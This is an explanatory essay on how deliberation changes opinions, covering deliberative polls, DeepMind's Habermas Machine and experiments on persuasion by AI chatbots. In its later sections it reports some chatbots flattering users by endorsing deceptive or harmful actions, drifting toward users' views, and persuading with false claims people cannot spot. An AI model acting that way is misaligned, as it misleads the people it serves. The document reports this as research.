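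Conformity cannot be the whole explanation. If people only moved towards the average of their own room, the overall spread would fall, but on 28 questions it rose. Luskin and colleagues measured the spread inside each group in 21 earlier polls, and their results also suggest that pressure within the room is usually not very strong. Calculating the rank correlation separately for each room would be a more direct check, but a group of eight people makes only 28 pairs, so the result for any one room would be unreliable.

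A third survey would also help. If the new order of opinions is mostly noise, it should change about as much by the third survey as the first order did by the second. If people have settled on views they can defend, their second and third answers should agree more closely than their first and second.

The control group also limits what one can say about the effect of discussion itself. The controls received no briefing material and heard no experts, so the comparison shows only the effect of the whole event. Some participants may have sincerely revised their beliefs while reading the briefing document, without any influence from other participants. The calculations also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022 the share of such answers among participants fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent, so the event seems to have helped some people form a view, but the figures for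 mixing exclude them.

### People who listened and said nothing

Goyal and colleagues had transcripts of a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions, so they could study it more closely. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a monthly grant of $1,000 to every adult. Language models scored 6,232 statements on their stance toward the proposal (0 for opposed, 1 for neutral, 2 for supportive) and, from 1 to 5, on how well the speaker supported them with examples or anecdotes. The researchers then compared rooms, adjusting for each room's opening opinion, the topic and the amount of talk.

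When a room's statements were one point more supportive on average, its opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale. When the statements also scored one point higher for justification, the same difference in support went with a shift of about 2.07 points.

Some speakers may already have come to support a proposal, so Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with the people who had said nothing on that topic, on average 28 percent of the room. Their opinions also moved with the support they heard, by 1.19 points. An extra point of justification raised this to about 2.10, so the link with justification was if anything stronger in this group.

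The silent participants are useful here because they had taken no public position on the topic, so they had nothing to retract or stay consistent with, and they answered in a questionnaire. They could still have been following the group. But someone who only wants to be on the majority's side has little reason to care whether the majority gives examples. The change in their answers depended on the examples, which is the best sign in these data that people were weighing what they heard.

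This evidence is only suggestive. The event had no control group, and the rooms were not set up so that some people heard well-supported arguments and others heard bare assertions. Speakers who give examples may also sound more confident, and listeners may have been responding to that. The scores are approximate too. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements for support or opposition, all four agreed on only 15, although the model's ratings were at least as close to the human consensus as a typical student's.

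An organiser could use the same idea in the library debate and check whether the opinions of people who never spoke shifted more in the rooms where somebody explained who uses the computers. The organiser would still need to contact them again. Participants in all three events filled in the second survey after the final session with the experts, when the arguments were fresh, so their answers cannot show what they thought a few months later.

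## How does the Habermas Machine bring people to agreement, and do they change their minds?

The silent participants in the college poll changed their answers without having taken a position in front of anyone. People who use the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements, are in much the same situation because they write to it in private. In October 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported experiments on it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups that used the machine were less divided afterwards. It is less clear how many people changed their minds, because participants usually said they hadn't.

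The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants work in groups of about five and discuss three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write a short opinion, usually with reasons.
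2. The machine drafts several group statements. Participants rate how far they agree with each one and how good its argument is, then rank them.
3. The top-ranked statement goes back to everyone, and each participant writes a critique of it in private.
4. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner. Participants rate and rank these too.
5. Participants choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision, and answer a few questions about whether their views have changed.

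Participants also rate a plain position on each topic, such as "We should lower the voting age to 16", before the first question and after the last. The wording stays the same, so a change in these ratings can't come just from someone liking a draft.

Two language models do the drafting. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. The larger one writes 16 candidate statements, and the smaller one predicts how each participant would rank them, given what that participant has written. The researchers trained the smaller model on rankings by earlier participants. For each person it gives every candidate a score, r, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that the person prefers one candidate to the other:

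P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73 percent.

The machine then uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. Suppose it has three candidate statements for a group of five townspeople. One recommends closing the library, one leaving it as it is, and one opening it three days a week and keeping the computers.

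| Predicted ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Close | Three days | As it is |
| Two people | As it is | Three days | Close |
| One person | Three days | As it is | Close |

"Three days" has the fewest first choices, so the usual ranked-choice election would eliminate it and then elect "as it is" by three votes to two. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. "Three days" wins because it beats both "close" and "as it is" by three votes to two. If no candidate beats all the others, the method compares the chains of victories that link them. With this method, near-copies of a statement also don't split its vote.

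The machine repeats this whole process to produce each draft that participants see. Participants then rank the drafts, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the result.

### A mediator who hears people separately

Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's approach as caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears from each person privately and the parties do not communicate directly. Human mediators use the same technique in disputes when the parties are more likely to be frank with a go-between than with each other.

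The Habermas Machine removes most of the threats to face that the resident would meet at the town hall. She writes in private that the library should close. The draft she gets back mentions people who rely on the library's computers, and she rates, criticises or endorses it without her neighbours seeing. Because they never learn her opening position, she cannot look incompetent for having forgotten the computers, inconsistent for changing sides, or disloyal to others who wanted closure.

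It may do even more for her neighbour. He can tell the machine that he applies for benefits at the library, and the draft can include the point without saying whose it is. That could bring out information he would keep to himself in a deliberative poll. In a group of five people who know each other, though, the others might guess that the point was his.

Caucus mediation also stops the resident from telling her neighbour that he changed her mind, although Cialdini's experiments suggest that, of all her neighbours, he would be the most likely to think better of her for it.

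The experiments did not measure how much the privacy helped. Most participants were recruited online and would probably never meet, so they had little face to lose, and no version had participants defend their opinions to each other in person. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This is consistent with caucus mediation removing social pressure, but without a face-to-face group for comparison, we can't tell how much pressure there would otherwise have been.

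### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received instructions and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

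The machine's statements averaged 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but did not find them significantly fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

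This is a modest victory over amateurs. As *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, points out, the mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. A professional might have done better. Two later studies of other systems also had encouraging results:

- Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave disputing participants an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI was significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion. There was weaker evidence that it helped people find a deal that suited both sides.
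- *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that prepares people for mediation. It raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and predicted their preferences more accurately (an average error of 0.61 against 0.95).

Neither finding shows that anyone's beliefs changed, but the second makes it more plausible that a machine can work out what people would accept without them having to say it to each other.

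The critiques also made participants like the statements more. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft in 64 to 68 percent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups. Everyone in these groups wrote critiques, then ranked statements the machine had written with and without them. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

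To measure division, Tessler and colleagues used the plain positions that participants rated before and after the three rounds. For each group and question they calculated:

group agreement = 100 × |number who agree − number who disagree| / number in the group

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Someone who chooses the neutral answer counts only in the group's size, so four people in favour and one neutral score 80. The change from before to after was:

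| | Change in group agreement, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, cohort 1 | +8.6 | 1.9 |
| Habermas Machine, cohort 2 | +9.3 | 1.5 |
| Habermas Machine, cohort 3 | +5.9 | 1.9 |
| Participants rated each other's opinions | −0.5 | 1.0 |

In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. The other two cohorts showed similar increases, as did a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

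The average rise of eight points is modest, equivalent to one person crossing from the minority to the majority in every fifth group and nobody else moving, because each such crossing in a divided group of five raises the score by 40 points. The measure also counts only which side people are on, so a move from strong to slight agreement doesn't change the score, but a move from slight disagreement to slight agreement can add 40 points.

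The study's most important comparison is in the last row of the table. These 372 people also wrote opinions, but then read and rated the opinions of others in their group instead of rating the machine's drafts. Group agreement didn't change, and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant. This suggests that drafting a common statement affects agreement in a way that reading other people's opinions does not.

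Tessler and colleagues say in their summary that convergence did not occur when participants "directly exchanged views". But these participants could not reply to each other, ask questions or answer objections, so this was not a comparison with ordinary discussion. They also skipped the critique stage, which gave them less reason to think about the question again. Some of the machine's advantage may come from that second round of thinking.

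An AI that joins a live conversation may do less to increase agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed by text chat how to split a budget between three charities. In the second study, which had 675 participants, each group held one five-minute chat with an AI that summarised the discussion, one with an AI that watched for problems such as premature agreement, and one without AI. Neither AI significantly increased agreement.

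The comparison may have been too easy for the groups without AI. They knew that the more they agreed, the more their choice would count towards a real donation of $7,200. Agreement was already about 91 out of 100 after the first chat, so the AI had little room to raise it. Still, the comparison shows that people can sometimes reach agreement just by talking, which participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no chance to do.

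### Did people revise their beliefs?

At the end of each round, participants said whether their view had changed. They reported no change in 60.3 percent of cases, a move closer to the group in 30.1 percent and a move in another direction in 4.6 percent. But when they had to choose between their original opinion and the final group statement as the better expression of their current view, they picked the group statement 66.6 percent of the time.

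In at least 27 percent of cases, participants said that their view had not changed but that the group statement now expressed it better than their own text. That is nearly half of the cases in which participants reported no change. The overlap must be at least this large because only 39.7 percent of cases had an answer other than "no change," which is too few to account for every choice of the group statement.

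Better wording is an obvious explanation for many of the endorsements. Participants had five minutes to write their opinions, which averaged 65 words. The machine's statements were about twice as long and drew on five people's reasons. A resident who wrote "it costs too much and nobody goes" may well prefer a paragraph that makes her point about costs more clearly, even if it includes a sentence on the computers that she would have left out. But better wording doesn't explain the rise in group agreement, which was measured from participants' ratings of the plain positions.

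People might also endorse a statement because it is too vague to object to. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the Habermas Machine's data, measuring vagueness by how much people would disagree about what a statement means in practice. For example, everyone can endorse "The town should value its library" while disagreeing about whether it allows the council to cut opening hours to one day a week.

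A language model invents such cases, and simulated people judge whether the statement allows each one. The disagreement over a case is 4x(1 − x), where x is the average answer, from 0 for no to 1 for yes. This is 0 if everybody gives the same clear answer and 1 if they are evenly split. The statement's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues found that in groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent of the position, vaguer statements got fewer strong endorsements and more slight endorsements or neutral responses. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. The researchers also found no reliable link between vagueness and support from both camps in four Pol.is conversations, including the one about Uber.

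This is useful evidence against the idea that the machine succeeds by being vague, but it depends on simulated judges. Dong and colleagues compared the judges' scores with real people's on just one subject, rules about speech at American universities, and the rank correlation was only 0.48.

Tessler and colleagues prefer the explanation that people accept a fair compromise. Someone may endorse a group statement because it came out of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their view. In their 2026 paper, they connect this with the idea in linguistics that "common ground" consists of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. People who endorse a statement in this way wouldn't be revising their beliefs, but their outward agreement needn't be bad if everyone understands that they are agreeing to a text and not giving up their opinions.

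But participants may not have understood it that way. They were asked whether they personally agreed with each statement, not whether they could live with it. A council that received the statement would also find it hard to tell which they meant. If the resident endorses "three days a week" as a fair deal and the council reports that she supports it, she has reason to feel misrepresented.

People may also have deferred to the machine. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and may have assumed it was neutral. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people's trust in the system may come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. They call for research into how such impressions affect the outcome.

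The preference for the Habermas Machine's statements doesn't show that people judged them critically, because people can like a process and trust it more while it is changing their decision. In Parisi and colleagues' study, participants preferred chats with an AI and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make members' contributions more equal. The problem-spotting AI also shifted some of the money, and one charity received 5.5 percentage points less than when no AI was present. The AIs often restated splits that a participant had proposed, which may have given unusual proposals more weight.

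Two of Tessler and colleagues' findings suggest that deference does not fully explain why people's views converged. People could tell which statements had taken account of the group's critiques, and preferred those, which they would be unlikely to do if they accepted any fluent text. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged about as much as when the machine's statement won. This fits the researchers' suggestion that caucus mediation produces the convergence, whoever does the mediating.

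The second finding is weaker than it looks. Everyone in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, so the effect can't be attributed to the human's statement alone. The analysis was also exploratory and included only rounds in which people had particularly liked the human's statement. Showing some groups only human statements would have been more informative.

The remaining explanation is that people really changed their minds. Much of the evidence for this is better than in most studies of deliberation. Participants rated their positions on the question itself, and they did so privately, so nobody was saving face. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their final positions reflected the opening positions of the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues infer that finding a good statement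 allowed people to shift, but people who had already moved towards the group would also be more likely to endorse its statement.

The machine can also give people something new to think about. In an example that *habermas machine* takes from the supplementary materials, a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning draft included a suggestion that none of the participants had made, that the government should raise turnout without coercion. Four of the five ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth stopped taking part around the critique stage and did not come to share that view. A moderator in a room would probably have noticed that someone had stopped taking part, but in caucus mediation the other members could not see it.

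However, the researchers did not run several of the tests for belief revision. They did not quiz participants on the facts. They measured convergence by which side people took, which does not show how much people changed places with one another, though someone could work that out from the public data.

Most importantly, the researchers do not seem to have asked participants for their views again later. Participants gave their second ratings at the end of the same session, at most about half an hour after discussing a question, and the paper describes no later survey. The virtual assembly met for an hour in each of three weeks, so the researchers could easily have asked in the third week about the topics from the first.

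Participants' own reports are probably the best guide to how many changed their minds. A rate of 30 percent means that, in a group of five, one or two people per question felt they had moved towards the others. Only about one group in five gained a convert on balance, so most of those moves must have been small or cancelled out by moves in the other direction. Presumably some people moved because they had found a reason to, and others because they had got used to a text they had read several times. The many people who endorsed the group statement without reporting any change more likely did so because it put their view in better words or offered an acceptable compromise.

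### No conversation between the participants

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly accept that it produces agreement but dispute whether the process is deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks the machine bypasses the disagreements and emotional reactions that help people understand each other's values. He also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without respect and trust, he says, the machine may create only "the illusion of consensus". Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, also objects that the design gives humans a secondary role.

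In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues concede that caucus mediation largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. But they think this matters more for people trying to end a conflict, who need to build trust, than for a committee, which may mainly need an agreed text. A cheap process can also include many more of the people a decision affects, most of whom would never get a seat at an in-person assembly.

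They add that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and usually felt they had influenced the result. These answers are about the process, though, and Sætra asked what participants thought of each other. Tessler and colleagues also mention that people rated discussions on the Stanford platform as highly as discussions with human moderators. People on that platform talk to each other, so this does little to defend a design in which participants don't.

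*Habermolt* (2026) proposes taking people further out of the conversation by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. It argues that participants are now the bottleneck in systems like the Habermas Machine, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If Sætra is right, using AI representatives would make the problem worse.

### No fact-checking

The machine works with whatever participants write. If five residents all believe that nobody uses the library, the machine will produce a well-written statement based on that belief, and they will probably endorse it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and noted that other democratic processes can also go wrong when people are ill-informed. Their virtual assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes.

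The researchers explain in the 2026 paper that they deliberately set aside the quality of information to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. To address it, they suggest that an AI could answer questions from a balanced set of documents, help each participant think through the topic before the group begins, or let participants attach notes to each other's factual claims. They also warn that an AI that chooses which facts people see could steer them towards a conclusion, and one that coaches people individually could manipulate them.

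These are only proposals so far. For now, an organiser can use the Habermas Machine in an ordinary assembly after participants have read the briefing documents and heard from experts. This order matters for changing minds as well as for accuracy, because a participant who reads only a summary of four other people's uninformed opinions has little reason to change her own.

### Agreement as the training target

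Google DeepMind trained the machine to produce statements that people would endorse. Several critics think this is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to reach consensus.

A related problem is that different voting rules "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs", as Cohen and Kugelberg write in a letter quoted in Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* In the library election, the same five rankings give the town a library that opens three days a week under one rule and leave the library as it is under another. Either way, the townspeople would see a statement with majority support, and probably wouldn't know that somebody had chosen the rule.

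Tessler and colleagues reply that people can reject or amend what the machine proposes, and that common ground need not mean a single shared opinion. A statement could record where the group agrees and disagrees, giving it an agenda for the next discussion. They say an AI mediator should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". They admit that the system assumes people are sincere. Someone who exaggerates an opinion in private may be able to pull the statement towards it, and nobody else in the group will see what they wrote. Exaggeration should have less effect than it would if the machine added up ratings, because the machine uses rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel.

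A statement that records disagreement would answer the critics well and suit the resident. She might happily endorse one saying that everybody wants people without a computer to be able to apply for jobs, and that two of the five think the library is an expensive way to provide this. She could then admit that the neighbour had a point without giving up her worry about the heating bill. But the statements in the experiments mostly expressed what "we" believe. The model that predicts people's rankings learned from which statements earlier participants liked best. If they preferred smooth statements to ones that spelled out their differences, the machine would tend to leave the differences out.

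## Do people revise their views more readily in private with an AI?

People who use the Habermas Machine write to it in private, but it replies only with drafts for the whole group. Other systems talk with one person at a time. Suppose the resident uses one at home before the town meeting. She types that nobody needs the library any more, the chatbot asks where people without a computer would apply for benefits, and she admits that she hadn't thought of that. No neighbour has seen her concede the point, and she won't have to face the chatbot socially afterwards.

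People seem likely to find it easier to revise a view in private with an AI than to concede the point to another person. For that to be true, they must feel less judged by an AI, and feeling less judged must make them readier to change their minds. There is fairly good evidence that people feel less judged, mostly from marketing research, but much less evidence that this changes what they believe.

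### Embarrassment in front of a machine

Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek ran seven experiments on embarrassing purchases, with more than 6,000 participants. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes one in which people imagined choosing between two online pharmacies, one with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80 percent of those buying diarrhoea medicine preferred the chatbot, but those buying hay fever medicine did not. In another experiment, people answering a dating app's sensitive questions, for example about body shape, disclosed more to an obvious chatbot than to a human.

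It had to be obvious that the chatbot was a machine. When people could not tell whether an agent was human, those who were easily embarrassed tended to assume it was, and some might then avoid it. An AI mediator with a first name and a friendly photograph could lose whatever advantage it has from being a machine.

*The influence of communicating agent on users’ willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024) reports three experiments with a similar result. People were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they worried less about the impression they were making. The difference was largest for people who are self-conscious in public and when the conversation involved sensitive information. Zhou and Li connect this with *mianzi*, a Chinese term for face.

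These studies measured whether people would use a chatbot and what they would tell it, so they are more relevant to the neighbour who applies for benefits at the library than to the resident. He has something private to reveal and might well tell a chatbot first. The resident has to admit that she was wrong, which people buying diarrhoea medicine don't have to do.

People who feel unobserved may also behave worse. Rohden and Espartel, in *Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior*, found that people who dealt with an AI when requesting compensation online felt less moral scrutiny and behaved less ethically. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, also found more unethical behaviour towards AI, but they attributed it to people expecting to feel less guilt afterwards. If guilt is the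 explanation, people would cheat a machine more readily than a person even if nobody could ever find out.

In either case, an organiser who makes it easier to be candid also makes it easier to lie. The neighbour could tell the chatbot about his benefits, but somebody else could invent a sick mother who depends on the reading room. That is a risk for any system designed, like the Habermas Machine, on the assumption that people are sincere.

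### The same argument from a machine and from a person

Researchers can test whether people concede more readily to a machine by keeping the arguments the same and changing who participants think is making them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They thought it plausible that people would be reluctant to admit doubt about a sensitive subject to another human, and that a private conversation with a language model would reduce that reluctance.

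Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the researchers had instructed to argue against the belief with facts. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and the others to an "expert".

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. It made no significant difference whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or an expert, or whether the model wrote in a more human style. In their closing comments, 45 percent of the participants assigned to the "expert" clearly referred to a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

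Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a clearer advantage for the AI. They thought people would be more defensive with a human because health is a more sensitive subject, partly to avoid losing face. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and each believed a conspiracy theory about the disease, which they debated with a chatbot for three rounds. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

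The result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People who thought they were talking to a human lost about 13 points of confidence in the theory, while people who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7. In a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence rose slightly. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and slightly more threatening to their face. Perceived neutrality helped to explain how much people's beliefs changed, but face threat did not.

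This is the most direct test of the face explanation, and the results did not support it, but the test has problems. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more gullible group. They had the model write in a blunter, more human way in both conditions, which may have seemed odd from an AI. They also measured face threat with questions designed for threats to social identity, such as whether the responses "undermined my sense of self-worth", but a person can lose standing with her neighbours without losing her self-worth, and vice versa.

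Neither of the two studies found that people concede more to a machine. Their results differ on whether a human label helps, perhaps because of the health topic or because people have become warier of AI.

However, the human in these experiments was a stranger in a chat window, while the resident's alternative to a chatbot is a room full of people she knows. If she conceded a point online, her neighbours would not hear about it, whether she was talking to an anonymous expert or an AI. Participants in both conditions therefore had little face to lose, and changing the label could not save them much. The experiments suggest that talking to a machine does not make a private conversation more persuasive, but they did not test whether a private conversation is more persuasive than a public one.

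### Why AI is persuasive

If an AI does not persuade people by sparing their feelings, something else must explain why it persuades them so well. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that tested eight versions of a debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. Beliefs fell similarly in most versions, which suggests that the effect does not depend on any one feature of the conversation's style.

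*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political subject.

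| Persuader | Increase in agreement over the control group, points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The human debaters helped choose the subjects, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win £1,000 if they performed best. But they wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

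The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but participants could have guessed, so the face explanation remains possible. Participants thought the slower AI seemed more human, so embarrassment in front of what they took for a person could explain why they conceded less to it. But the number of claims also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive, and in those conversations there was no AI to put participants at ease. The researchers also mention a study in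 which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

Less embarrassment does not seem to make an argument more convincing, but it might affect whether people start the conversation, what they admit during it and whether they later tell anyone they were convinced. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and measured only the ratings and, in the fourth experiment, a donation, so their results don't rule out these effects.

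Their results also raise doubt about how much of the change was belief revision, because most of it did not last. When the researchers contacted people from the three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that some people had changed their minds and were not only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

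Participants were not very good at spotting false claims either. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If the resident reads 37 claims about libraries in a quarter of an hour, she may be sincerely persuaded without knowing which claim persuaded her or whether it was true. If an organiser asked for her reasons the next day, her answer might be vague.

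People do resist an AI they suspect of having an agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see an AI as biased rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was meant to persuade them, even though nearly all its claims were accurate. These results fit Ballot and colleagues' finding about neutrality. The resident will probably care less about whether she is talking to a machine than about whether the council that wants to close the library set it up.

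### Conversations in which views barely moved

A chatbot can argue against someone's view and still change it very little. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025, *Beyond One-Way Influence*) recruited 266 Americans and gave each one a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, instructed to take the opposite side. Others debated with a version that knew personal details about them. A control group read one opposing statement and could search the web.

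On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points after debating with the ordinary chatbot, 0.93 after debating with the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group. These differences were not statistically significant. The chatbots' positions moved further, by 1.19 and 1.48 points respectively, generally towards the person's view. People did not notice how far the chatbot had moved.

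The control group had also seen the case against their view, so the experiment shows that a debate added little to reading a statement, not that people can't be persuaded. With about 80 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The experiment still reveals a practical problem with chatbots that drift towards the view of the person they are debating, as they soon stop giving that person anything to reconsider.

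*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports more opinion change. Of 83 participants, 59 percent of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who talked to a balanced one. But 33 percent also changed after talking to a chatbot that always agreed with them, so much of the change was not due to opposition. The researchers identified the changes from the conversation logs, and some people may have agreed only outwardly, even with a machine, to end the argument.

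Commercial chatbots tend to agree too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A resident who told such an AI about the heating bill might lose no face, because she would not have to concede anything, but come away feeling understood and keener to close the library.

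### Talking to an AI before the group meets

A chatbot that asks questions without arguing for a side could still help people prepare for a discussion. Political theorists, following Robert Goodin, call weighing the considerations by oneself "deliberation within". In a 2003 study of citizens' juries by Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, participants' attitudes shifted more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

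Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether an AI could guide this stage. They asked 1,173 Americans about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes) to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

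- **AI conversation.** A chatbot asked them to set out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The researchers had instructed it to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences.
- **Written questions.** They answered similar questions in writing, without help.
- **Unrelated video.** They watched a video that had nothing to do with the policy.

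They then rated the policy again, discussed it by anonymous text chat in 391 groups of three, and gave a final rating.

The AI conversation improved the discussions. A language model scored each relevant message for qualities such as how well it justified its point and how it treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations (*d*) higher than the video groups, so about 62 percent of them scored above the median video group. They also scored higher than the groups that had answered written questions (*d* = 0.27), which did no better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started on different sides.

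One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, talked to participants beforehand and scored their discussions afterwards. Li and colleagues found good agreement when they compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. Its scores might still have favoured phrases that people had picked up from it.

The AI conversation did not make people change their minds more overall, but it did change when they did so:

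| | AI conversation | Written questions | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the group met | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the group met | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the group met | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

More than a sixth of the people who watched the video changed their rating, so some of the movement in every group was noise. Talking to the AI raised that share by roughly 13 percentage points. The pattern reversed during the group discussion, when ratings moved by 0.70 points among people who had watched the video and 0.55 among those who had talked to the AI.

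When the resident changes her mind could matter a great deal for face. If she does so at home the evening before the meeting, she arrives with nothing to take back, whereas by the time she changes it at the meeting, her neighbours have probably already heard her argue for closure. The Geneva students who took no position at the start seem to have drifted with their groups, but a private conversation would let the resident form reasons for her view before committing to it publicly. Li and colleagues could not show that this saves face, though, because their participants were anonymous strangers.

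The group discussions also brought ratings closer together. The gap between the two most distant members shrank by an average of 0.56 points when the discussion followed the AI conversation, 0.45 when it followed the written questions and 0.37 when it followed the video. Each reduction was statistically significant, but this does not show that the reductions differed from one another. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats, which is some evidence that the AI was not steering people towards a side.

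People who answered the written questions thought they understood the policy less well than the other participants did, but they took slightly more extreme positions than the people who had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. Commitment could also have contributed, since these participants had just written down their stance, as some of Deutsch and Gerard's students had.

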